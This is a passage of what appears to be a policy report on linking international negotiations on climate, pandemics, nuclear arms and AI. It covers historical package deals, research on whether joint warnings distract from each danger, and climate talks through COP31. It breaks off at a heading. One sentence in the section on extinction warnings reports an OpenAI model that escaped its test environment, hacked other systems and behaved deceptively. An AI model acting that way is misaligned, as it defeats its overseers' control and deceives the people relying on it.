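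A package deal also creates more ways to fail. Suppose four negotiations each have an even chance of success, and success in one has no effect on the others. If governments insist on all four or nothing, their chance of any agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If they negotiate the four separately, they have a 94% chance of at least one agreement and will reach two on average.

This calculation understates the benefit of linkage, because it assumes that linking issues does not improve the chance of agreement on each. In the example above, X and Y each had no chance alone and a good chance together. But to produce two agreements on average, a package of four needs a 50% chance of passing as a whole, so linkage would have to raise the chance for each issue from 50% to about 84%.

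Linking issues can also restrict governments' choice of partners. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, model countries that can make separate agreements with different partners on different subjects, then add a rule that every agreement must cover several subjects. Under such a rule, the European Union could not make a deal with China on climate alone and leave nuclear arms negotiations to the United States and Russia.

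Ernst Haas argued in *Why Collaborate?* (1980) that governments decide which problems belong together by redefining issues as their knowledge and goals change. For example, officials who learn that software could mislead a nuclear commander may begin to treat AI and nuclear warning as one subject.

### Trade offers in alliance talks

The effect of linkage is hard to test because records of treaties survive much better than records of failed negotiations. Paul Poast's *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012) addresses this by combining a database of military alliances with his own record of failed alliance talks. It then matches talks that included an offer of trade cooperation with similar talks that did not, based on factors such as the size of the countries' armies and whether they shared borders.

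Between 1860 and 1945, an offer of trade cooperation raised the chance of an alliance by 36 percentage points. The true effect may be smaller, because historians could easily have overlooked trade offers in failed talks. When Poast allowed for missing offers, he found that the effect could be at most 23 points, which is still substantial.

The offers also seem to have made alliances more reliable. In his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, Poast examined buffer states, which are in constant danger of invasion because they lie between two rivals that have recently fought. Those whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and fewer betrayals by their allies than other buffer states.

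Linkage did not help in every period, however. Poast found that trade offers reduced the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points in negotiations from 1815 to 1859, though he warns that the sample was small. A plausible explanation is that many governments did not want the trade on offer. European governments did not widely accept free trade agreements until Britain and France signed one in 1860, and many people had suspected British free-traders of looking after British industry. When Spain asked for help against rebels in its colonies in 1816, for example, Britain demanded that Spain open those colonies to British trade, and Spain refused.

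Governments also used this kind of linkage very rarely. Poast's full list covers 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which only 12 included a trade offer and another eight included an offer of aid. His results therefore depend on few cases, and diplomats who made such offers may have had reasons for optimism that matching could not account for.

These talks resemble the joint agenda only slightly. They involved two to five governments, each able to deliver what it promised. They linked two subjects, security and trade, on which one side could reward the other directly. The results are better evidence of what three presidents might achieve in Shenzhen than of what a conference of nearly 200 countries might achieve on four dangers.

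### Farmers and exporters

In *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (2001), Christina Davis studied American attempts to open the farm markets of Japan and the European Union between 1970 and 1999. Farmers in both places were well organised and strongly opposed them. In one protest, Japanese farmers drove tractors through the Ginza, an upscale shopping district in Tokyo.

Davis treated each farm product in each negotiation as a case, with 153 for Japan and 114 for the EU in her main analysis. She recorded whether Japan or the EU opened its market a lot, a little or not at all. She also rated how firmly farming was tied to other industries in the talks, from zero when they covered farming alone to three when governments had to accept or reject everything together.

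Moving from the lowest rating to the highest raised the predicted chance of major opening by about 70 percentage points in Japan and 41 in the EU. Davis argues that this happens because a package brings new people into the argument at home. A Japanese carmaker has little reason to care about rice imports, but if its access to foreign markets depends on a deal about rice, it will lobby against the farmers. Japan's exporters did this in the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks of 1986 to 1994, and the government gave up its complete ban on imported rice.

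A vague link between issues achieved much less at a 1998 meeting of Asian and Pacific economies, where governments discussed several industries together but let each country decide how far to go. Japanese business stayed largely silent, and Japan's government refused even a small concession on fish. A summit that put climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI on one agenda without making any agreement depend on the others would be much more like the 1998 talks than the Uruguay Round.

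A ruling that Japan had broken trade law also raised the chance of major market opening by 66 percentage points, nearly as much as linking issues in a firm package did. Similar rulings had no clear effect on the EU. American threats raised the chance by 38 points in Japan, though they worked poorly when the ruling party was weak. Japan was less likely to open its market when several countries made the demand together, so bringing more governments into a negotiation may not increase the pressure to agree.

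Davis gave her highest rating mainly to the Uruguay Round, so some of the effect may come from other features of those talks. The round also concerned one broad subject, trade, and companies could see what they would gain. Lobbies for the joint agenda are harder to find. A vaccine maker gains nothing in particular from fewer warheads, and a solar company has little stake in whether AI developers test their models. Chip makers are more promising. If a government lets them export only to countries that accept AI safety rules, they have a reason to want more countries to accept the rules.

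### Trade penalties in the laboratory

A climate club like the one William Nordhaus proposed would use trade to make countries cut emissions. Vaaßen, summarising work by the economist Giovanni Maggi, calls this "participation linkage", because a country that stays out of one agreement is penalised under another.

In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) tested this idea with 600 students at two German universities. In groups of five, the students chose whether to contribute to a public good over 25 rounds and earned money according to the results. When the public good and trade were separate, each player always earned 3 points more by not contributing. After the first five rounds, groups could vote to link the two, so that contributors and non-contributors both gained less from trading with each other.

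The link made contributing worthwhile only if enough others did the same. In the harder version of the game, a player who contributed earned 14 points if the other four did too, compared with 13 for holding back. If one of the others held back, contributing earned 11 and holding back earned 12. A player who contributed alone earned 2. The easier version had larger gains from trade, so contributing earned more than holding back as long as at least three of the other four contributed.

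The voting rules made a large difference. In some groups, a single player could impose the link on everyone. Under this rule, every group playing the harder version tried linking the issues at the first opportunity, but coordination failed about half the time, and groups rarely recovered. On average, players in the linked game did not earn significantly more than those who kept the issues separate.

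Other groups needed four votes out of five to link the issues, and anyone who voted for the link then had to contribute. Only 40% of these groups adopted it at first, but 75% had by the end, and nearly everyone in them contributed. Groups that kept the issues separate contributed only about a quarter of what they could. A majority vote that didn't commit anyone to contribute worked no better than letting one player impose the link, so the commitment was what helped.

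The Montreal Protocol's entry threshold worked this way, and it is a poor model for a non-binding pact. The experiment is also limited because all the players were equally powerful, whereas the United States can do far more damage with a tariff than Montenegro can. And Barrett and Dannenberg assumed that countries would trade freely if nobody linked the issues. In reality, a failed attempt to link them could start a trade war and leave everyone worse off than before.

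The joint agenda has a further problem that the experiment avoids. A country can withhold trade from one partner as a penalty, but most of the benefits on The Elders' list go to everybody. If one government broke a promise on emissions, the others could hardly punish it by neglecting disease surveillance or building more warheads, since they would endanger themselves too. Linking agreements on these public goods therefore does not make any of them easier to enforce.

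Vaccines, clean-energy finance and access to computing power can serve as rewards or penalties. Any serious bargain across the four subjects would probably have to use one of these.

### Four historical packages

The largest successful package is probably the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Governments began negotiating it in 1973, covering nearly every use of the oceans, including fishing, shipping, research and mining. Coastal countries wanted control of resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Naval powers would accept this only if their ships could still pass freely through straits. Poorer countries wanted a share of whatever companies mined from the deep seabed.

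In a passage quoted in *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), Haas called the talks a case of "premature" packaging and said that weak countries had devised it as a bargaining strategy. He thought the concerns had little in common except being "situated on or under the water". The blogger who quotes him calls this "really wrong", and some evidence supports the blogger, since at least one strong country also wanted a package. *July-August 1973 Preparatory Meeting for the Law of the Sea Conference*, an American planning paper in the CIA's archive, recommends seeking an overall package that would cover the full range of US interests.

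The package succeeded, but slowly. Governments adopted the convention in 1982, after nine years. It allowed no reservations, so a country could not join without accepting the rules on seabed mining. The Reagan administration rejected those rules and voted against the whole convention. Governments had to rewrite the mining rules in 1994 before most rich countries would join. The United States has still never ratified the convention, although its navy benefits from the rules on navigation.

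Ocean issues also belonged together more naturally than the four dangers do. Governments could not easily settle fishing zones without settling shipping routes, because the two can occupy the same water, but they can agree on the number of Russian warheads without deciding how to share vaccines.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's "grand bargain" is a narrower exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, which bound them as soon as they joined, while the nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament but set no deadline.

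The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, so the countries without nuclear weapons had some leverage because they could threaten to let it lapse. In 1995 they agreed to extend it forever in return for further promises, including the completion of a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Governments finished the test ban treaty the following year, but it has never taken effect. The exchange has helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states down to nine. It has done much less for the countries that wanted disarmament, which now have little leverage short of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

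Henry Kissinger used linkage as a general method of diplomacy rather than to write a single treaty. According to the Nixon Foundation, Sebenius, who co-wrote a book about him, says Kissinger looked at how issues and regions affected one another instead of treating each negotiation on its own merits. In 1969, Richard Nixon and Kissinger, his national security adviser, delayed arms talks with the Soviet Union to get Soviet help over Vietnam and the Middle East. They got little help, and the talks began that November anyway.

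The United States and the Soviet Union signed a set of agreements in 1972, including SALT I on nuclear weapons and a trade deal. Congress then added a link that Kissinger did not want, making normal trade conditional on the Soviet Union letting more people, especially Jews, emigrate. The Soviet government responded in January 1975 by cancelling the trade agreement, and Jewish emigration fell well below its 1973 level.

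The Doha round of trade talks, which began in 2001, was a package deal. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed that nothing would be final until they had settled everything, from farm subsidies to services. By July 2008 negotiators' positions had converged on 18 of 20 topics, according to Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general. The talks collapsed because they could not agree on the nineteenth, which was how far poorer countries could raise tariffs to protect their farmers from a surge of imports.

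The members had used the same all-or-nothing method successfully in the Uruguay Round. But a country that rejected the Uruguay package would have stayed outside the new WTO, whereas a member that rejected the Doha package kept its existing trading rights. The members eventually made progress by splitting up the Doha package and agreeing separately on simpler customs procedures in 2013. That agreement took effect in 2017, while the rest of the round remained stalled.

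### Pathogens for vaccines

The talks on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) show that a bargain can be hard to reach even when both halves concern the same subject. Companies need to get samples of a new virus, or at least its genetic sequence, quickly to design vaccines and tests. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the genome.

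In return, the countries supplying pathogens want a reliable share of the products. The main pandemic agreement already sets a target for participating manufacturers to give WHO rapid access, in a pandemic, to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce, at least half of it as a donation. Negotiators still have to work out the contracts and procedures for doing this.

WHO's members have linked sharing samples to receiving benefits before. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. Four years later, WHO's members agreed on a system for influenza in which companies that receive samples sign contracts promising vaccines, medicines or other benefits. The countries now negotiating on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) want to do this for many more diseases, but companies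 can now often work from a genetic sequence without receiving a sample.

Countries disagree most about timing. A country would share a pathogen at the beginning of an outbreak, but the guaranteed products might arrive only after WHO had declared a pandemic emergency, a stage most outbreaks never reach. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some rich countries want access to pathogens that could cause smaller international emergencies but are unwilling to promise products during them. One delegate from a developing country told him that such countries could not accept a duty to share without contracts and early benefits.

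An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a country loses 1 unit of value by sharing a pathogen, and receives vaccines worth 20 units if the outbreak becomes a pandemic. If one outbreak in 50 becomes a pandemic, the expected benefit is only 0.4 units, and the country does better to keep its samples. If the country also receives products worth 5 units in smaller emergencies, and one outbreak in five becomes a smaller emergency, the expected benefit rises by 1 unit to 1.4, which exceeds the loss from sharing.

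Rich countries also have a reasonable worry about timing. Many of them want governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The European Union fears that a country might otherwise not report one because nobody is ill yet. Other governments want to assess the risk first, arguing that some new viruses scientists find in remote animal populations pose no immediate danger to people.

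Enforcement is difficult because anyone can copy a genetic sequence once a laboratory has published it, and the country that supplied it cannot take it back if a company breaks its promise. The country's bargaining power also shrinks as the disease spreads, since doctors elsewhere will soon have their own samples.

*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a proposal by African governments for what they call a federated model. Samples and data would stay with the countries or regions that collected them. To get access, a manufacturer would have to accept an agreement with the country or region and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. This would let the country or region withhold access, but it could slow research if companies and officials had to complete paperwork during an outbreak.

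Some negotiators argue that companies will get the sequences anyway, so strict conditions would achieve little. Pakistan, speaking for its region in November 2026, replied that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it. A company planning to sell a vaccine worldwide may well prefer a clear legal right to use the data, but it will be less willing to sign a demanding contract if it can get the same sequence elsewhere for free.

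Negotiators now broadly agree that the system should use both a list of known pathogens and a set of criteria for new ones. They have not agreed whether sharing will be a legal duty, and probably won't until countries know what they will get in return. Adding climate finance to the talks might give rich countries another reward to offer, but negotiators would still need a way to trace copied sequences.

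### What could governments trade for AI rules?

Computing power is the most obvious reward for accepting AI safety rules, because many countries want it and a few control the supply. In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, proposed Chips for Peace, under which the United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and keep nonmembers from undermining the rules. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, Dwight Eisenhower's plan to share civilian nuclear technology.

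Robert Trager and colleagues had suggested a stricter version the year before. An international body would certify whether each country enforced minimum AI standards. Members could then refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or refuse to sell those countries chips. These penalties resemble the trade penalties in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, and like them would probably work only once enough important countries had joined.

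The American government briefly tried a bargain of this kind. In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration limited most countries to about 50,000 advanced AI chips over several years. It offered to double the limit for governments that brought their policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy into line with Washington's. The offer linked AI to energy, though the rule was mainly meant to keep chips away from China. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

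Two months later, in July, Trump's officials said that Nvidia could resume selling its H20 chip to China, which they had restricted in April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. Chips are evidently valuable enough to trade for concessions on other issues. But a government that can trade them for magnets, investment or export markets may not choose to trade them for concessions on safety.

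Competition between suppliers is another weakness. Suppose a country would gain 6 from access to computing power and lose 2 by accepting safety rules. It would accept both for a net gain of 4. But if a rival supplier offered the same computing power without conditions, the country would take that offer and gain 6. The exchange works reliably only if the United States and China set similar conditions, which they would first have to agree on.

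The form of access also affects whether a supplier can enforce the deal. If it sells chips outright, it cannot easily get them back, though it could withhold the newer ones the buyer will want in a few years. If it rents out computing time in its own data centres, it can cut off a customer that breaks the rules. If it hands over a finished model, the customer can keep a copy for good, much as a company can keep a genetic sequence. Countries receiving access will prefer a form that can't be withdrawn, because they won't want their hospital systems or tax offices to depend on a foreign government's continued approval.

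Climate finance is a less natural exchange for AI rules, and no major government seems to have proposed it. The companies that most need to accept such rules are in the United States and China. The US government has ordered its withdrawal from the climate convention, so it would be unlikely to restrain its AI industry in return for progress on climate. Poorer countries do want climate finance, but few of them can build frontier AI, so paying them to accept limits would achieve very little for now. It might achieve more later if more countries became able to build such systems.

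Such a bargain could still suit particular pairs of governments. The European Union might offer India finance for clean power if India agreed to common tests for advanced AI. But India would then have a reason to treat its cooperation on safety as a favour to Europe, even where testing also protected Indians. If the two disagreed over a test, Europe would have to choose between paying anyway, which would make the condition meaningless, and stopping a project that was cutting emissions.

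A simpler offer would cover only AI. Richer governments could pay for the inspectors, secure data centres and trained staff that a country needed to follow the rules, as the ozone fund paid to replace harmful chemicals. A dispute about an AI model would then put the AI money at risk but would not interrupt the construction of solar plants.

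## Does warning of several dangers at once win or lose support?

Campaigners can warn of several dangers in one appeal without governments having to trade concessions. But a joint warning is only worthwhile if it persuades people and politicians more than separate warnings would. Research on how people worry gives some reason to expect that it would persuade them more, and some to expect that it would persuade them less.

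According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, associated with the psychologist Elke Weber, people have a limited emotional capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. If so, the dangers in a joint letter would compete for readers' concern. The rival hypothesis is that worry spreads, because someone who has lived through one disaster may take others more seriously.

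Perhaps attention is limited but worry is not. A person might hardly mention climate change for a year and still think it just as serious. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether attention and worry are limited in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*.

### Did COVID-19 reduce concern about the climate?

The pandemic was a natural experiment because it suddenly gave nearly everyone something new to worry about. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Three of the survey's four ratings of how serious climate change is did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, less than a tenth of the typical spread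 in people's answers. Belief that climate change is real rose by a similarly small amount.

When asked about the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. For the UK alone, the two were almost level.

Attention changed much more. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

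Sisco and colleagues also found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. The supplement to an earlier version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, even shows worry about the climate rising very slightly as cases increased, though worry about the economy rose about six times as fast.

The results vary from place to place. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, followed a panel of 7,998 Norwegians and found a small fall in climate worry between January 2020 and January 2021. But fear of climate change rose in 19 of the 27 European Union countries after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to *Climate Change Worry before and during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, which compares surveys from January and autumn 2022. Europe had its hottest summer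 on record between those surveys, so the war may have had little to do with the rise.

The best evidence that worry spreads from one danger to another comes from Ukraine. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly worried about bad weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those who reported relatively little impact. After allowing for age, sex and region, the most affected group had 2.35 times the odds of high rather than low worry. But the survey took place only once, so it cannot show that the war caused the worry. Anxious people may have been more likely to report both a large impact from the war and high worry about the weather.

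These studies suggest that a new crisis does little to reduce a concern people already hold firmly. Evensen and colleagues think climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. AI is a much newer concern, so it could be easier to displace.

Losing attention could also matter in the long run. The psychologist Kellen Mrkva found that people rated a threat as more severe after focusing on it a few times for a few seconds (CU Boulder, 2020). A letter to world leaders is mainly an attempt to get attention, which seems to be the scarcer of the two.

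### What happens when a message mentions a second crisis

The closest test of a joint warning is an experiment that Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite, which involved more than 21,000 people in 17 countries in April 2022. Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian aggression as well as climate change supported climate policy less than those who read about climate change alone. About 28% of those who read a neutral sentence supported taxes on fossil fuels, compared with around 40% of those who read about the climate crisis alone and roughly 30% of those who also read about COVID-19 or Russia.

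This weakens the case for joint appeals. It also complicates The Elders' complaint about short-term thinking, because support was still about 37% when the message stressed that climate damage might be distant and uncertain. Distraction seems to have affected participants' support more than short-sightedness did.

The result may not apply directly to the 2024 letter. The researchers deliberately set the other crises against climate change, whereas the letter's signatories present their four dangers as parts of one problem. The researchers also asked only about a fuel tax, so they could not tell whether mentioning COVID-19 had raised support for health spending, which a joint campaign would count as a success.

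Other crises do not always reduce support, either. In *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans’ willingness to support climate measures*, Rinscheid and Koos report a 2022 survey experiment with 5,438 Germans. They found that the economic effects of the war in Ukraine did not make people less willing to support climate action.

An average can hide changes in who supports a policy. Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, asked 12,325 people in six European countries about the same three energy policies, including nearly doubling the share of renewable energy. Some first read an introduction about energy security, and the others read one about climate change. Average support was nearly the same in the two groups, at 4.79 and 4.76 on a seven-point scale. But the climate introduction had quite different effects depending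 on which crisis had most changed how people saw their future.

| Most important crisis | Share of people | Effect of the climate introduction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 24% | +0.24 |
| Energy | 17% | +0.09 (not statistically significant) |
| Health | 17% | 0.00 |
| Immigration | 20% | −0.17 |
| Economy | 21% | −0.32 |

Multiplying each effect by the size of its group gives a total of about −0.03, so the gains and losses almost cancel out. Campaigners who added climate change to an appeal about AI might similarly trade some supporters for others. This could still be worthwhile if the new supporters were more active or influential. But Lindahl and colleagues replaced one reason with another and did not test an introduction that gave both, which might have pleased or irritated both groups.

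### Do stories about extinction distract from AI's present harms?

Some critics make a similar claim about AI alone, that warnings of extinction draw concern away from its present harms, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none.

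In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, the effect on catastrophe ratings was 0.25 points, but the effect on immediate harm ratings was weaker and no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

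The one hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction. The third experiment was larger and showed no such drop. Together, the experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about AI's present harms, at least in the first few minutes after reading.

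*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts this but points out that it leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. A regulator with ten inspectors cannot send them all to two places, even if newspaper readers can worry about two things at once. Both sets of headlines were about AI, so the experiments cannot show whether AI competes with climate change or nuclear war. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how important other social issues were, but do not give the answers in the main article.

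Extinction warnings may also do little to persuade people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that they have not produced sustained public mobilisation. When the researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children did best and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Part of the paper's explanation is that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine exponential growth.

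Warnings of existential risk can be more persuasive when they describe something that has already happened. In July and August 2026 Engagious, a research firm, played messages about AI to groups of American conservatives and liberals. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), this had "a sizable persuasive effect", and many participants were horrified.

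Focus groups are small, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. Still, the result suggests a weakness in the 2024 letter, which relied on distinguished names and cited no visible harm from AI. An appeal about AI may gain less support from adding three other dangers than from adding one good example of such harm.

### Would AI gain or lose from the company?

Rethink Priorities polled people on the 2023 extinction statement, which grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites two other polls with the same wording. In 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement, but in 2024 only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

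None of these polls shows whether the comparison helped, because nobody read a version without it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that comparisons might cause a backlash, though people who object to them are not necessarily less worried about AI itself. Some people may also have taken "alongside" to mean that AI was equally important, and others only that it belonged on the list. Among those who disagreed with the statement, 43% of younger people and 28% of older people said that other problems mattered more.

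Support for AI regulation in the United States crosses party lines. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) finds that 66% of Americans want more regulation, including 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans. Only 12% want less. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and government-designed tests. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) finds that distrust of large technology companies is also bipartisan.

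This may not last. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* shows Democrats with a significant advantage on AI, so Republican politicians may come to see it as their opponents' issue.

Support for domestic rules also doesn't necessarily extend to global ones. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep America's lead over China. Some of the conservative men in the Engagious groups had the same worry, though most of those men supported a binding international agreement, presumably because it would restrain China too.

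Climate change would divide people more clearly along political lines. In a 2020 survey of mostly Western countries, Pew Research Center found that people on the left tended to worry more about the climate, while people on the right worried more about terrorism and large-scale migration. Trump has withdrawn the United States from WHO but agreed to talks on nuclear risks, so the pandemic treaty would probably put off more Republicans than arms control would, though voters do not always follow their leaders.

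Even good polls on each subject could not predict support for a joint appeal. Suppose that 66 people out of 100 want AI rules and 55 want a stronger climate policy. If people sign only when they agree with both parts, between 21 and 55 will sign, depending on how much the two groups overlap. If they sign when they agree with either part, between 66 and 100 will sign. Adding climate change to an AI appeal could therefore reduce its support by as much as two-thirds or increase it by as much as half.

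### Have joint appeals changed policy?

The first draft of the Summit of the Future's pact came out 20 days before the 2024 letter, so comparing it with the final text gives a rough indication of the letter's influence. Governments made progress on AI at the summit but weakened most of the text on the letter's other subjects, so it is hard to see the influence of a joint appeal. The progress on AI had also begun before the letter, with António Guterres appointing his AI advisory body in October 2023.

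The single-issue letter protesting the removal of fossil fuels from the pact is slightly more likely to have influenced governments, because they later restored the language on transitioning away from fossil fuels. But they had already accepted that language in Dubai and might have restored it anyway.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the 2023 extinction statement in full in her State of the Union speech that September and called for a global panel on AI like the IPCC. This shows that a joint appeal can get into a leader's speech, but she might have proposed the panel without the statement.

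Researchers can measure attention more easily than influence. In *Global climate marches sharply raise attention to climate change*, Sisco, Pianta and colleagues used internet searches in 46 countries to study the effect of protests. Researchers could look for a similar rise in searches about all four dangers after the 2024 letter. A rise in searches about AI would be the hardest to interpret, because OpenAI unveiled its video generator Sora on the same day as the letter.

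### An experiment on the joint agenda itself

No known study has compared the 2024 letter, or anything much like it, with separate appeals about the same dangers. A fairly simple experiment could do so with seven groups. One group would read the joint letter, and four would each read about a different one of the dangers, in a letter of the same length from equally well-known signatories. A sixth group would read all four single-issue letters over several days, and a control group would read something unrelated. With about 1,600 people per group, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. They would need around 11,000 people in total, roughly as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

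Participants would then say whether they supported each of the four requests and decide whether to give part of their payment to a campaign. The researchers would repeat the questions a month later. They would also compare supporters of different parties, which would require a larger sample. If the joint letter raised support for AI governance more than the AI letter did, that would suggest that concern about one danger spreads to others, while a worse result would suggest that the other dangers draw concern away from AI.

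Politicians may respond differently from the public, so researchers could also send the different letters to randomly chosen members of parliaments and count how many replied, asked a question in the chamber or proposed an amendment. A politician who receives four separate requests can assign each to a specialist adviser, but a joint letter may not become any one adviser's responsibility.

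## What happened to the four negotiations after 2024

Governments have had nearly three years to act on the joint letter's four requests, and their record is a rough test of two explanations for inaction. The Elders believe weak leadership is the common obstacle. If so, the same governments should be holding up all four negotiations, and the talks should go well or badly together. Scott Barrett argues that the problems differ in structure, in which case each negotiation should have its own opponents and results.

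### Climate: a pact that either side could refuse

Climate negotiators had their main success early. At COP29 in Baku, in November 2024, rich countries agreed to take the lead in raising at least $300 billion a year for developing countries by 2035, triple their previous goal. India's delegate objected immediately after the deal was adopted, calling the figure an "optical illusion".

Governments made less progress on fossil fuels. They had agreed in Dubai in 2023 to transition away from these fuels, but in Baku they could not agree on how to follow up. At COP30 in Belém in 2025, more than 80 countries asked for a roadmap for the transition. Others kept it out of the final decision, so Brazil, which held the presidency, pursued it as a voluntary project.

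COP31 met in Antalya in November 2026, with Turkey hosting and Australia leading the negotiations. The two presidencies proposed an overall political statement called the Antalya Pact. *COP31 ends with no major deal* (Das, 2026) reports that the last draft reaffirmed the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C while accepting that temperatures would probably pass it within years. The draft also aimed to raise electricity's share of final energy use to 35% by 2035 and vastly expand carbon capture. allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026) reports that an early draft called for a transition away from fossil fuels, but the last one only recalled the Dubai agreement, without using the words "fossil fuels".

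The European Union, Britain, Panama and several other countries refused to accept this. Ireland's climate minister, speaking for the EU, called the omission "unconscionable". The conference ended on 22 November, two days late and without a pact. It was the longest COP ever, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

Observers disagree about who caused the collapse at COP31. In The Elders' *Mary Robinson on COP31's inability to deliver an agreement* (2026), Robinson accuses the Turkish and Australian presidencies of a "shameful lack of leadership". She also blames Saudi Arabia and Russia for obstructing any mention of fossil fuels, and wealthy countries for delaying a decision on money for adaptation (preparing for the effects of a warmer climate). She defends the countries that rejected the pact because they wanted a stronger one.

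In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the collapse on the EU's threat to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy group that usually sides with developing countries, and rely partly on unnamed sources. In their account, many developing countries would have accepted the pact even though it offered them little on finance. Some also thought the EU was hypocritical to demand an end to fossil fuels after turning to Africa for gas.

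The two sides disagree on the numbers. allAfrica reports that more than 130 countries wanted to reaffirm the Dubai agreement. Chatterjee and Kung reply that negotiating groups with more than 100 members did not support putting the roadmap in the pact. The climate convention has 198 parties, so at least 30 countries would have to be on both lists. Both counts could still be right, because a government can support the Dubai agreement but oppose a roadmap for carrying it out, and a group's official position may not be the view of every member.

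Under consensus, a government can stop a text because it thinks the text is too strong or too weak, which makes it hard to count the "blockers". Calling Saudi Arabia or the EU the obstacle assumes a view about which text the conference should have adopted.

The presidencies seem to have managed the end of the conference badly. Chatterjee and Kung report that delegates received no new texts between Thursday and the early hours of Sunday, and that several groups of developing countries heard nothing from the presidencies for days. Robinson would presumably agree. But better chairing would not have given Saudi Arabia a reason to accept the EU's wording.

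Governments were deciding on other subjects separately, so the pact's failure did not stop them from adopting decisions on adaptation, technology and help for workers whose industries will shrink. Carbon Brief describes several of these results as limited or procedural. Governments left open a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation finance, and failed to agree on the programme for cutting emissions, what national climate plans should contain, and how the convention should make decisions. Under the draft rules, unfinished items return automatically the following year, so the parties will again have to seek consensus on whether to change how they make decisions.

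The countries that wanted to move faster acted outside the formal talks. About 80 signed up to the 35% electrification target, and growing coalitions promoted roadmaps away from fossil fuels. These efforts may have complicated the talks, as some developing countries warned the Australian negotiators that they would not join a consensus on any pact that included voluntary initiatives.

### When should climate scientists report?

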